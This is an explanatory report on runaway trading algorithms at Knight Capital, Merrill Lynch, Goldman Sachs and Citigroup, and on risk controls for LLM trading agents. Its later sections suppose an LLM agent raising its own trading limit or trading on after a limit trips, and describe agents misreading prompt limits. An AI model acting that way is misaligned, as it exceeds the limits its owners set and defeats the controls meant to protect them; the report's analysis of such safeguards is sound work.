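# What runaway trading algorithms teach about AI agents that handle money

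## How trading programs and LLM agents place orders

Algorithmic trading is the use of computer programs to send buy and sell orders to financial markets, usually without a person approving each one. By May 2010, electronic systems carried 88 percent of futures and options trading at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), according to *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler Before the Senate Committee on Banking* (2010). Gensler then chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which regulates US futures markets. Electronic trading was faster, but it removed an unplanned safeguard. The Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012) describes how the clerks who passed paper orders along could spot mistakes at each step. Since the move to electronic trading, trading programs have lost hundreds of millions of dollars in under an hour, deepened market crashes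 and carried out illegal strategies.

Some trading programs now run on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. In an LLM agent, the model chooses actions and carries them out through software tools, such as one that places orders or makes payments. By September 2026, the broker Robinhood had reported more than 150,000 accounts for customers' trading agents (Wang and Saxena, 2026, *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*). Conventional trading programs have a much longer record of failing with real money. How far that record applies to LLM agents depends on how an order reaches the market and what the program behind it was for.

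### From decision to trade

An exchange keeps an order book for each security, which lists the waiting offers to buy and sell at each price. The highest price a buyer in the book will pay is the bid, the lowest price a seller will accept is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. A trade happens when a new order matches a waiting one.

A market order buys or sells at once at the best price available, whatever that turns out to be. In an example from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investor bulletin *Understanding Order Types*, an investor sends a market order to buy 1,000 shares when the best offer is $3.00. Five hundred shares trade at $3.00, the offers at that price run out, and the other 500 trade at a higher price. A large enough market order, even one sent by mistake, can move the price a long way in a moment.

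A limit order sets the worst price its sender will accept. If the market does not reach that price, the order waits in the book until it trades, expires or the sender cancels it. Spoofers mislead others about supply or demand by placing orders that they intend to cancel before the orders trade. A stop order stays inactive until the price reaches a chosen level, then becomes a market order. Investors use stop orders to limit losses, but these orders can trade far from the chosen level. In a falling market, one stop order can push the price down to the level that triggers the next.

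Ordinary customers reach the exchange through a broker, which either sends the order for them or lets them use its access. The exchange's matching engine, the software that pairs buyers with sellers, completes the trade, and the exchange reports it back. The Chicago Fed found that in 2012 some exchanges sent these reports within microseconds, while others sent them hours later or at the end of the day, so a firm could be slow to learn what it owned.

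Settlement, the transfer of shares and cash, comes later. In the United States it has taken one business day since 28 May 2024, according to the SEC's *New “T+1” Settlement Cycle*, so shares sold on Monday change hands on Tuesday. The delay doesn't give either side a right to back out. A mistaken trade generally stands unless the exchange undoes or reprices it, a power known as erroneous-trade cancellation.

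### Programs that fill orders and programs that seek profit

Suppose a pension fund wants to sell 90,000 shares. A single market order of that size would use up the waiting bids and get a poor price, so the fund uses an execution program to split the large "parent" order into many small "child" orders. According to Gensler, the client only has to pick an algorithm from a drop-down menu, set the time allowed, the maximum share of market volume and how much of the order others can see, and then click "OK".

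The simplest schedule spreads the order evenly over time. Over 300 minutes, the program sells 300 shares a minute. Another common method follows the market's volume. If *V* is the number of shares that traded in the last minute and *p* is the chosen participation rate, the next child order is *p* × *V* shares. At a rate of 10 percent, the program sells 400 shares after a minute in which 4,000 traded, and 4,000 after a minute in which 40,000 traded. Neither calculation uses the price, so unless the client adds a price limit, the program keeps selling at whatever price buyers offer. The second method also sells faster when volume rises.

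Any such program also has to track how much of the parent order it has filled, and stop when nothing remains. Feldman's case brief *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* describes the order router that Knight Capital, a US broker, used to take in parent orders and send child orders to market. The router failed in 2012 because it did not correctly track how much of each parent order had been filled.

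Unlike an execution program, which has a task to complete, a market-making program has a monetary objective, meaning a goal stated or rewarded in money. It keeps limit orders on both sides of the book, say a bid at $9.99 and an offer at $10.01, and earns two cents each time it buys one share and sells another. It can lose money on the shares it holds in between. If it has bought 10,000 shares at $9.99 and the price drops to $9.90, it has lost $900, which is what it earns from 45,000 pairs of trades. Market makers therefore cancel and replace their orders constantly, sometimes within microseconds, and can withdraw altogether when prices swing sharply.

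Retellings of the famous incidents often miss this distinction. The SEC found in its *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* against Knight that the firm's router was processing 212 small retail orders when it malfunctioned. Gensler told the Senate that the large seller in the flash crash of May 2010 was hedging a stock portfolio through a broker's algorithm set to stay at about nine percent of market volume. Neither program was designed to make a profit, so although both incidents are good evidence about missing limits, they reveal little about how profit-seeking software behaves. An analysis of either case therefore has to start with what the program was instructed to do.

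### An LLM agent in the same terms

*Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 185 studies, divides an LLM trading agent into four parts: perception, memory, reasoning and execution. In *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital*, Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026) describe these parts at work with real money. For 21 days in February and March 2026, their platform, DX Terminal Pro, ran 3,505 agents, each trading its owner's cryptocurrency among twelve speculative tokens.

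The platform assembled a text for the model about 12 to 15 times an hour. It contained market data, the agent's holdings, its recent actions, stored notes, the time and the owner's preferences, which were set through five sliders (including one for trade size) and written strategies. The model reasoned over this text and had to answer with exactly one tool call: buy, sell or observe. Software outside the model then checked the call against the balance, the list of permitted tokens, a cap on trade size and the owner's limit on price slippage, and sent it to market only if it passed. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a later platform from the same group, which offers its agents ten tools and runs them on schedules ranging from every 15 minutes to every four hours.

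An order needs a side (buy or sell), a size, and usually a limit price and an expiry time. A model that answers "put a fifth of the portfolio into this stock" has supplied few of these, so other software must add the rest. That software must also handle orders that the broker rejects, that fill only in part or that time out, the three failures that Xia and colleagues list. If an agent's memory records a half-filled order as complete, the agent will plan its next trade around holdings it does not have. Some researchers also use LLMs to split parent orders into smaller ones, but the survey *Agentic Quantitative Trading* (2026) reports that most of the evidence on LLM execution comes from backtests (trials on past prices), replays and dry runs.

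LLM agents can take far longer to decide on a trade than conventional trading programs. Wang and Saxena put a high-frequency program's response time at under 0.0001 seconds and an ordinary trading algorithm's at under 0.1 seconds. They then timed TradingAgents, a popular open-source design in which several LLM roles debate each trade. Its median decision took more than 240 seconds even in the fastest configuration, at least 2,400 times as long as the ordinary algorithm. This delay doesn't make the agent safer, because its orders travel as fast as any others once sent. A safeguard that waits for the model's next decision may also act four minutes late.

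LLM agents are also less predictable than an execution program, which computes the same child order from the same volume every time. Barton and colleagues gave models each recorded market situation three times and required a trade. Claude Fable 5 changed its choice of asset or direction in 35 percent of the situations, and two Qwen models did so in roughly 90 to 95 percent. The changed choices performed no worse, but the inconsistency makes testing before launch a less reliable guide to what the agent will do afterwards.

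Small changes to the prompt can also affect the model's reasoning. Before DX Terminal Pro opened, a sentence about the 2.3 percent trading fee was in the eighth paragraph of the prompt, and the model cited fees in 3 percent of its reasoning traces. When Barton and colleagues moved the sentence to the first paragraph, without changing the wording or the model, the figure rose to 74 percent.

### Malfunction, harmful interaction and misconduct that pays

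In a malfunction, the market receives orders that nobody meant to send. The cause may be a bug, a wrong setting or a mistyped figure. The owner is usually the main victim and wants the program to stop.

Trading programs can cause damage in combination even when each one works as its owner intended. For example, a run of correctly placed stop orders can drive a price down step by step. Looking for a broken program in such a case won't reveal the cause.

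A program can also achieve its financial goal illegally, for example by spoofing. The program is working properly, and its owner may be pleased with the results. A kill switch, which stops one program or firm from trading and cancels its waiting orders, does little to prevent this misconduct when the only person who can use the switch is profiting from it.

It is harder to say what counts as a malfunction with LLM agents, because part of their specification is prose. In the tests before DX Terminal Pro's launch, the phrase "allocate up to 33%" was meant as a ceiling, but agents treated it as a target, and some traded repeatedly to get back to it. The code had no errors, but this was still a malfunction because the designers had not wanted those trades. Malfunctions can also be hard to diagnose. When a trade doesn't happen, the model may have been confused, but Barton and colleagues point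 out that the cause may equally be contradictory instructions from the owner, stale memory or a check that correctly refused the order. Telling these causes apart requires a log of the whole path from instruction to settlement.

### Where a safeguard can sit

The objective can include a safeguard. "Sell 90,000 shares today at no less than $20" sets a minimum price. "Sell at a tenth of market volume until done" sets no limit on price, and "make money" doesn't rule out any method.

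Inside the program, the builder can add tests, counters and loss limits. *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents* (2026) presents a design with a separate risk stage that can shrink or block a decision before it becomes an order. Instructions in the prompt are a much weaker control. On their second platform, where agents traded with borrowed money, Barton and colleagues instructed the model to calculate how far the price could move before the venue would forcibly close the position. Agents stated the figure in 45 percent of the turns in which they opened a position, but still chose the same position sizes. The venue forcibly closed 5.8 percent of the positions with a stated figure and 1.2 percent of the others. The prompt worked rather like a soft warning, an alert that a person can dismiss.

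The broker can impose a hard limit, a cap that software outside the trading program enforces and that neither the program nor its user can override at the moment of trading. In the United States, the market access rule, SEC Rule 15c3-5, has required brokers to keep automated risk limits since July 2011. Under *17 CFR § 240.15c3–5* (2011), the broker's systems must reject orders that would exceed pre-set credit or capital thresholds, fall outside appropriate price or size limits, or appear to be duplicates. The broker must keep the financial controls under its "direct and exclusive control", so customers cannot loosen them. DX Terminal Pro had no broker and relied on its own checks instead. Its contracts let the agent's operator swap tokens but not withdraw funds or change the owner's settings.

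Exchanges can refuse orders as well. According to Gensler, in 2010 CME rejected orders priced outside a set band, capped order size and paused trading for five to ten seconds when it detected a looming cascade of stop orders. An exchange can also impose a trading halt, a pause for everyone trading a security or a whole market. Because it receives orders from many firms, it can interrupt a harmful interaction among them better than any broker can, but only on its own market. However, one exchange told the Chicago Fed that it could detect a runaway algorithm that moved prices sharply but not one that accumulated shares slowly.

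The law mostly applies after the fact, through fines, prosecutions and rules about who bears a loss. It can also cover misconduct that automatic limits cannot detect. For example, a spoofing order may have an ordinary size and price, but it is illegal because the trader intends to cancel it.

Not every layer of checks worked. Chicago Fed researchers interviewed more than 30 market participants and found that some trading firms ran fewer checks on some strategies to save time, and that some brokers relied entirely on the exchange's controls, which do not stop every erroneous order. One firm had a second runaway algorithm because of a bug it introduced while fixing the code behind the first. Two of the four clearing brokers, two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms and every exchange in the study had experienced at least one errant algorithm.

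## Knight Capital, 2012: an order router that did not stop

On the morning of 1 August 2012, Knight Capital lost more than $460 million because its order router, SMARS, malfunctioned and kept trading to fill customer orders that had already been filled. According to the SEC's order against the firm, Knight accounted for about ten percent of all trading in listed US shares in 2011 and 2012, and SMARS alone accounted for roughly one percent or more.

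### A reused flag and a missed server

The New York Stock Exchange planned to open the Retail Liquidity Program, for small investors' orders, on 1 August. Knight wrote new code for SMARS so that its customers could take part. Knight meant the code to replace Power Peg, an old function it had stopped using in 2003 but left on its servers. The new code also reused a flag, a yes-or-no marker attached to an order, that had once switched Power Peg on. A "yes" sent the order to the retail program on servers with the new code, but still started Power Peg on servers with only the old code.

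Power Peg had been defective since 2005. Until then, a counter had added up the shares traded so that the code would stop once the parent order was full. That year, Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the router's code to use it in another application, which disconnected it from Power Peg. Knight did not retest Power Peg, so for seven years its servers held code that could keep sending orders after the parent order was full.

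Starting on 27 July 2012, Knight installed the new code in stages on the router's eight servers, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure that required a check. The SEC concluded that such a check could have revealed the missed server and prevented the incident.

At about 8:01 a.m., orders for early-morning trading under the retail program reached SMARS, and an internal system began sending automatic e-mails that named the router and described the error as "Power Peg disabled". A group of Knight staff received 97 of these e-mails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in.

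### How 212 orders became four million trades

When the market opened, the seven updated servers handled their orders correctly. The eighth ran Power Peg and sent child orders in rapid succession for every flagged parent order, regardless of how many shares it had already traded. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but SMARS never received that information.

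Over 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders produced more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for 397 million shares. That is about 19,000 trades per customer order and nearly 1,500 trades a second. The average trade was about 100 shares, so almost any single order would have looked ordinary, and a cap on order size would probably not have caught the fault.

Knight ended up with an unwanted net holding of about $3.5 billion in 80 stocks. In 74 others it had a net short position of about $3.15 billion, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy them back. Its own trading had moved many of the prices. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than ten percent while Knight accounted for over half the volume. A firm that drives a price up while buying and then has to sell usually gets back less than it paid.

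The SEC also charged Knight under the short-selling rules, which require sellers to label short sales as such and to have reason to believe that they can borrow the shares for delivery. During the malfunction, SMARS labelled many of its short sales as ordinary sales, and Knight had not arranged to borrow shares for them.

Knight's staff tried to find the fault while the router was still connected to the market. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working. Going back to the previous version is a common response to a failed update and works if that version is safe, but Knight's previous version contained the fault. Incoming orders were still written for the new version, with the flag set to "yes", and without the new code that flag started Power Peg on those seven servers too.

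### Why no safeguard stopped the orders

Knight had controls against erroneous orders in its customer interface, its order management system and its system for matching customers' orders internally. These controls all came before SMARS, the last program before the exchange. They had nothing to catch, because the 212 incoming orders were genuine and the error arose in SMARS itself. Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving SMARS with the orders that had entered it. Even a crude comparison of total shares would have shown the difference almost at once.

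SMARS had a price cap based on the best bid and offer when the parent order arrived. It prevented the router from buying at more than 9.5 percent above that offer or selling at more than 9.5 percent below that bid. But Knight did not apply the cap to orders that came in before the opening and were meant for the exchange's opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even if Knight had applied it, the cap would have been a weak protection, because a router can lose a great deal of money by trading without end at prices that have moved by only five percent.

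Knight's main risk-monitoring tool, PMON, showed positions only after trades had happened. Senior staff saw a large position building in PMON when the market opened, but the tool could not block orders and gave no automatic alerts. It did not display the position limits, so anyone watching had to remember them. It also lagged when volume was high, and on 1 August its reports were inaccurate.

The position was building up in the 33 Account, where Knight temporarily put trades that its systems could not match to an unfilled customer order. The account had a gross position limit of $2 million, which counts holdings and short positions together, but Knight had not connected this limit to any system that could block an order. Because the account collected trades from several sources, staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from.

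An enforced $2 million limit on the account would have applied regardless of where the positions came from. Knight's final positions, $3.5 billion and $3.15 billion, totaled $6.65 billion. Over 45 minutes, that averages about $2.5 million a second, a rate at which the account would have reached the limit in about one second. The real positions did not grow evenly, but even at a hundredth of the average rate, the account would have reached the limit in about 80 seconds. Knight lost about seven cents per dollar of its final positions. At the same rate, it would have lost about $140,000 on a $2 million position.

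Such a limit works only if it also counts orders that have been sent but not yet filled. Some of Knight's trading groups had position limits, but these left out unfilled orders. A program that sends 1,500 orders a second could therefore commit the firm far beyond its limit before the first trades appeared in the total.

One of Knight's trading groups already had some strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a set limit. Knight had no equivalent for SMARS, and no procedure telling its technicians when to disconnect a faulty system. The technicians looked for the cause while millions of orders went out. With a kill switch and a rule for using it, they could have stopped the router before looking for the cause.

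### A rule that was already in force

The market access rule already required brokers to have most of the controls Knight lacked, and the last of its requirements took effect on 30 November 2011, eight months before the malfunction. The rule covers a broker's trading with its own money as well as orders it passes on for customers. Brokers must set aggregate capital and credit thresholds for each customer and for the whole firm, and must check the price and size of orders both individually and "over a short period of time". An aggregate check of this kind could have stopped a flood of 100-share trades.

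The rule also requires a broker to keep a written description of its controls, review their effectiveness at least once a year, and have its chief executive certify every year that they comply. Knight did all of this, though not well. The SEC's account of this process is the most useful part of the case for anyone who relies on audits, because each review ended in approval.

In its first assessment, in 2011, Knight mostly listed its existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. Nobody considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or whether a monitor that could not block orders was enough. The written description left out the firm's Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders, and did not cover its Lead Market Making desk until July 2012. Staff disagreed about whether some review procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to note that it existed.

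In March 2012 the chief executive certified that Knight had "processes" to comply with the SEC's market access rule, but the rule requires certification that the controls do comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was an unintended drafting error and that the chief executive believed the firm was in compliance. Eight senior employees had signed supporting statements in a report with a similar error. They sincerely believed what they signed, but none of them had tested that belief against a failure of the router.

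Knight also had an earlier warning. In October 2011 it ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery systems with made-up data. On Monday morning the market making desk was still using the test data to generate real price quotes, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight limited that system to market hours, made it stop quoting after a trade, and added an item to a checklist. The SEC criticised this response as too narrow because Knight fixed the particular fault and did not ask whether it could stop erroneous orders from any system, whatever the cause.

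The SEC (2013) described the Knight settlement as its first enforcement action under the market access rule. Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings. The law firm WilmerHale noted in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* that exchanges had brought smaller cases under the rule since December 2011, but the SEC had issued no formal guidance on it. Brokers therefore had to learn from the Knight order how broadly the SEC would apply the rule. The SEC applied it to more than the listed order checks, also faulting Knight for how it installed software, kept unused code and responded to incidents. WilmerHale noted that some of these findings resembled a separate regulation on technology systems that the SEC had proposed but not yet adopted.

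Knight paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant to review its controls. Its trading loss was 38 times as large as the penalty. Knight was trading with its own money, so it already had reasons to be careful, and the fine added little to them. Those reasons had not prevented the loss. A penalty matters more when the harm falls on somebody else, as it did in several of the later cases.

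### Limits set too high to work

Between late 2012 and mid-2014, the broker Merrill Lynch caused at least 15 market disruptions with erroneous orders, according to the SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016). Two of the disruptions cut the share prices of Anadarko Petroleum and Qualys by 99 percent, though both recovered within seconds. Another lowered Google's share price by nearly 3 percent in less than a second.

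Merrill had the kind of control that Knight lacked. *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, published by SEC Actions, describes Merrill's controls as hard blocks. But senior managers in the business units had set many of the thresholds so high that almost no order could reach them. In one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day, Merrill allowed a single order of 5 million shares, or about 63 days of trading. Some strategies had limits of 25 million shares, which Merrill cut to 50,000 after the SEC began to investigate. Merrill paid $12.5 million, then the largest penalty under the rule, without admitting or denying the findings.

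The rule leaves room for this because it requires "appropriate" thresholds and "reasonably designed" controls without giving numbers. Fixed numbers would not work for every stock, since a sensible limit for Google would be far too high for a company whose shares hardly trade. But without them, a firm can set a hard limit so high that it gives no protection and still pass an inventory of its controls. Firms also have a commercial reason to choose high limits, because low ones often hold up genuine customers and nobody complains about a high one until it is needed.

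Regulators were still finding the same fault a decade later. Liquidnet, which runs private trading venues for large investors, paid $5 million in January 2025 to settle charges that included poor credit limits. According to Global Relay's *SEC fines ATS operator over Market Access Rule, Reg ATS violations*, it had "nearly always" set a customer's limit at $1 billion, whatever the customer's finances. TD Securities and Cowen, a broker that merged into it, had a control that compared orders with a stock's average daily volume. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* puts the threshold at 500 percent, so an order for five normal days' trading would pass. The firm later reduced it to 30 percent. In 2023 Cowen told four market regulators that it had corrected this weakness or was correcting it, but it did not. The deficiencies lasted in one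 form or another from November 2021 to April 2026, according to FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*. The combined fine, including a related case, was $225,000.

A well-chosen limit can still miss orders that take an unusual route. The April disciplinary summary from the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA, 2026), the US brokerage industry's own regulator, describes such a gap at the broker Instinet. Instinet's software normally refused orders beyond a client's total credit limit, but a coding error let them through when a trader at the firm chose the venue by hand and added instructions for dividing the trade among accounts.

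*In the Matter of UBS Securities LLC*, a settlement with one of Cboe's exchanges, describes a market order that the US broker of the Swiss bank UBS received on 7 March 2025. The order was to buy 100,000 warrants, which are rights to buy a company's shares later at a fixed price. The best offer was $0.041, so the whole order would have cost $4,100 at that price. A volume check paused the order, and staff released it. UBS had designed its system so that a released order met no further checks.

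The software then split the order into child orders and based each one's price limit on the market quote at that moment. The quote rose as the purchases went through, so the next child order had a higher limit. The price went above $4,500, so a single warrant cost more than the entire order should have. The exchanges later cancelled the trades at $0.04 and above. For most shares, UBS stopped buying when the price had moved too far from its level when the parent order arrived. It did not apply this control to warrants, because they fall outside the Limit Up-Limit Down bands that the control relied on. At both Knight and UBS, the runaway orders were exempt from the price cap. UBS paid $15,000, plus $15,000 in a related case.

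FINRA's *2026 Annual Regulatory Oversight Report* (2025) lists such failings among its current findings: thresholds that do not suit the business, order types left out of price checks, temporary limit increases that nobody reverses, and separate systems that never add up a customer's total. Fourteen years after the rule took effect, the report recommends testing whether hard blocks actually trigger. Knight's reviewers could have learned more from one such test on SMARS than from their inventory.

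Enforcement cases cannot show how many disasters the market access rule has prevented, because an order that a limit correctly blocks seldom becomes a case. None of the later cases described here involved a reported loss on Knight's scale, which is consistent with the rule having helped, but Knight's example may also have made firms more careful. The cases do show that the existence of a limit is poor evidence of protection. Judging the protection also requires knowing how high the limit is, which orders it covers and whether it has been tested recently.

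### Enforcing the same limits on an LLM agent

When an LLM agent trades shares through a US broker, these rules already apply to the broker. FINRA calls its own rules technologically neutral. In its report, it warns that AI agents may act beyond what the user intended and suggests that firms consider guardrails to restrict what agents do, but it proposes no figures. The market access rule covers securities on exchanges and similar venues, so it doesn't cover an agent's card purchases. The software that releases the money has to apply the controls a broker would, both for those purchases and for agents that trade from a crypto wallet without a broker.

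That software should sit after everything that can create or change an order. The code that completes an LLM agent's order may also resend it if no reply arrives. If the first order did trade and only the confirmation was lost, each retry would buy the same shares again, which is the same fault as Knight's on a small scale. A check at the exit would cover every order sent, whereas a check on the model's decision would cover only one sensible purchase. Giving each decision its own number, and refusing a second order with the same number, would stop the repeats.

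Checking an agent's trades against its instructions is harder when the agent is told to make money. Each of Knight's 212 parent orders was for a set number of shares, so there was a correct total to compare against. An instruction to make money has no such total, so the customer or the broker has to set a maximum position and a maximum amount of trading per hour or day.

The software can enforce the position limit by accepting a new order only if *G* + *W* + *q* is no more than *L*, where *G* is the gross value of what the agent holds, *W* is the value of its waiting orders, *q* is the value of the new order and *L* is the limit. Knight's trading groups did not count waiting orders. Orders that reduce a position need a separate rule, or an agent at its limit could not sell.

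Robinhood's agent accounts already cap part of the risk. Customers open a separate account, and the agent can use only the money they deposit there, according to FX News Group's *Robinhood launches Agentic Trading and Agentic Credit Card*. For an agent that buys shares without borrowing, this is a strong hard limit, and its default is an amount that is meaningful to the customer, which makes it much better than Liquidnet's $1 billion. It would be weaker for futures, where a trader can lose more than the original deposit. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Robinhood planned to add futures and options after starting with shares.

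A separate balance does not limit how often the agent trades. Suppose an agent with $5,000 buys and sells its whole holding every five minutes and loses 0.2 percent to the spread each time. After a 6.5-hour trading day it has lost about $720, although it never held more than $5,000 of shares. Only a cap on turnover or on the day's losses would stop it. The balance also does not control the price of an order in a thinly traded stock. And if thousands of customers' agents try to buy the same stock at once, their combined orders can move the price even though each agent is within its own limit. Only the broker or the exchange can add up those orders.

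Robinhood also sends a notification for every trade, shows a live activity feed and lets customers disconnect the agent at any time. These features are useful, but like PMON, they offer protection only while somebody is watching. An automatic limit should come first, followed by a notification that it has tripped. Limits that the customer has to switch on have a similar weakness. Robinhood (2026) lets holders of its card for agents choose whether to set a monthly spending limit, which doesn't protect customers who never set one.

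When a limit trips, the software should cancel the agent's pending orders, refuse new ones and wait for a person. It should not let the model try to fix the problem with its trading tools still connected, which would repeat what Knight's technicians did. The agent also should not have the password or permission to raise its own limit.

Restoring an earlier version needs care too. An LLM agent depends on a model, a prompt, stored notes and tool definitions, and an operator may reverse a change to one of these without reversing the others. For example, an update might change an order's "size" from a number of shares to a number of dollars. The agent then writes a note to buy "500" of a stock priced at $200, meaning $500 worth. If the operator restores the old trading tool but leaves the notes alone, the order becomes one for 500 shares, or $100,000. A position limit outside the agent would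 block the order even if nobody understood the mistake, provided that the limit covers this kind of order and someone has recently tested it by trying to exceed it.

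## Goldman Sachs 2013 and Citigroup 2022: safeguards that staff overrode

Knight's router had no limit that could block an order. Goldman Sachs had such a limit a year later, and it tripped when the firm began sending many mistaken orders, but an employee lifted it. At Citigroup in 2022, a trader dismissed hundreds of warnings with a single click. The employee and the trader both lacked information they needed to make the decision, but the software let them go ahead.

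### Goldman Sachs: the blocks tripped and an employee lifted them

Goldman traded options, which are rights to buy or sell shares at a fixed price, with customers who sent their orders electronically. A matching engine compared these orders with Goldman's conditional offers, known as axes. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that an axe was supposed to stay inside the engine until a suitable customer order arrived, and that only the matched pair would go to an exchange.

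On 20 August 2013, the morning after a software change, a configuration error turned axes into live orders, all priced at $1. According to the SEC (2015), Goldman sent about 16,000 of these sell orders to options exchanges in less than an hour, before regular trading opened, offering options for as little as $1 whatever they were worth. The employee who configured the software did not "fully understand the technical operation" of the new order flow, according to an SEC finding quoted in the law firm Katten Muchin Rosenman's *Bridging the Week* (2015), and nobody had adequately reviewed his work.

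Goldman's systems automatically blocked outgoing options messages when their rate passed a set level. The blocks tripped that morning, and an employee in Mission Control, the unit that monitored the bank's trading systems, lifted them repeatedly before the market opened and for two minutes afterward. He believed he had the authority to do so, and nobody objected, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). He had not asked the options traders for authorization.

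Goldman stopped creating the orders before the market opened and began cancelling those it had sent, but was too late for many of them. About 1.5 million contracts, covering 150 million shares, traded within minutes of the opening. Goldman lost about $38 million. It could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled or repriced many of the trades.

A block on the message rate detects unusual speed, which may come from a fault or a busy morning, and whoever lifts the block has to find out which. At Goldman, the best clue was the previous day's software change, but the firm had not told Mission Control about it, as ThinkAdvisor's *Goldman Sachs Pays Fine for Roiling Options Market in 2013* (2015) reports. The lack of objections was poor evidence that lifting the block was safe, since colleagues may not have known it had tripped.

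The SEC found failures that went beyond one employee's mistake. Goldman had not properly distributed its policies on the blocks, and the responsible staff did not fully understand them. Its price checks were also unreasonably wide before the market opened. With price bands like those it used during the day, Goldman would have intercepted thousands of the obviously mispriced $1 orders without anyone having to interpret a burst of messages.

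Goldman also calculated its use of capital only every 30 minutes and had no automatic way to stop orders when it passed its limit. This separate failing played no part in the incident, but 30 minutes is a long gap between calculations, given that Knight's whole malfunction lasted 45 minutes.

Goldman paid $7 million to settle the charges under the market access rule, without admitting or denying the findings. In its commentary, Katten Muchin Rosenman objected that regulators tend to judge a policy by its outcome. On this view, Goldman probably had reasonable policies that a few employees failed to follow, and no policy can anticipate every breakdown. That would be a fair defence if an employee had ignored a clear rule, but Goldman's staff did not understand the rule. The defence is even weaker for the price checks, because Goldman already used tighter ones for the rest of the day.

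### Citigroup: 711 warnings and one button

On 2 May 2022, a UK public holiday, a client asked Citigroup's London broker to sell futures on a world share index. To offset part of Citigroup's risk from the trade, a trader planned to sell European shares, starting with $58 million worth. The *Final Notice* (2024) from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened next.

A spreadsheet tool that the trader could have used to build the basket of shares was unavailable, so the trader entered the order by hand. The order system had separate fields for the basket's dollar value and the number of index units, and the trader typed 58 million into the units field. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created 349 share orders worth $444 billion in total.

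The trader did check the total, in a field that normally multiplied the number of units by the index price. But a data feed was down, and the software used −1 in place of the missing price. The field showed −58,000,000, which looked right because the trader meant to sell $58 million of shares. Other fields on the same screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

At 8:56 a.m. a window opened with 711 warning messages, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. It offered two buttons, "Cancel all" and "Override soft warnings". Hard limits produced 65 of the messages, according to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and large investment firms. The other 646 were soft warnings, which the trader could dismiss all at once without scrolling through them. One warning, at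 the bottom of the list, concerned the size of the whole basket, but because of the missing data it showed only that the system could not find the value.

The trader clicked "Override soft warnings". A second window then showed the correct value of the remaining orders, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders went to an execution program that spreads sales over the day according to each stock's usual trading volume at each time.

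The program had been selling for about ten minutes when the trader opened a risk screen to check a colleague's entry. The screen showed an unexpected short position of $800 million that was growing quickly. The trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders and succeeded at 9:10:30. By then the program had sold $1.4 billion of shares, 24 times what the trader had meant to sell. An index of European shares outside the UK had fallen just over 4 percent within five minutes of the first sales.

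Citigroup lost $48 million. The FCA fined it £27.8 million and the PRA fined it £33.9 million, both after a 30 percent discount for settling.

### What the hard limits stopped

The regulators' figures make it possible to follow the basket through each control:

| Stage | Share orders | Value |
|---|---:|---:|
| The trader created the basket | 349 | $444 billion |
| Hard limits in the order system blocked | 58 | $248 billion |
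| The execution system did not accept | 7 | $7 billion |
| The execution program received | 284 | $189 billion |
| Controls suspended during trading | 242 | $163 billion |
| Orders free to trade until the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6 billion |

The hard limits blocked more than half of the basket by value, whichever button the trader pressed. The 646 soft warnings stopped nothing.

Citigroup's soft warnings, which traders could ignore, had much stricter thresholds than its hard limits. A warning appeared when an order passed $50 million or 30 percent of a stock's average daily volume, or when a basket passed $100 million. The hard limits, which traders could not ignore, were $2 billion and 200 million shares per order. The orders that got past them averaged about $670 million each.

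It also had no hard limit on the total value of a basket, although its New York desk had used one since May 2013. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have prevented the incident. Another hard limit, which blocked orders above 95 percent of a stock's average daily volume, would also have stopped the whole basket. Citigroup applied it only to orders that bypassed its trading algorithms, and this basket went through them.

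Within two weeks, Citigroup had extended the volume limit to these orders, cut the limit per order from $2 billion to $250 million and set a basket limit of $4 billion. The basket limit is still 69 times the size of the sale the trader intended. A much lower limit might block genuine business, since the client's trade alone had given Citigroup an exposure of more than $1 billion. A firm still has to rely on other checks, including people's judgment, for orders between the size of an ordinary trade and that of the largest legitimate one.

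Soft warnings are meant to prompt that judgment. The FCA criticised Citigroup's window as poorly designed and argued that good pop-ups make traders pause and review an order. A shorter list with the total at the top would have been better, but the trader also approved the second window, which was short and showed the correct total. Better design can make a person more likely to notice a mistake, but it can't guarantee that they will.

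Controls inside the execution system suspended another $163 billion of orders after trading began. Most of the suspensions came from a limit on the message rate, the same kind of control that Goldman's employee had lifted. Citigroup also had staff with authority to release suspended orders, but neither regulator describes anyone doing so that morning. A separate control suspended sales of a stock once its price moved too far, but it stopped only eight orders. Citigroup had raised that control's threshold from 5 to 15 percent in March 2020, when the pandemic made markets volatile, and had not reviewed it since.

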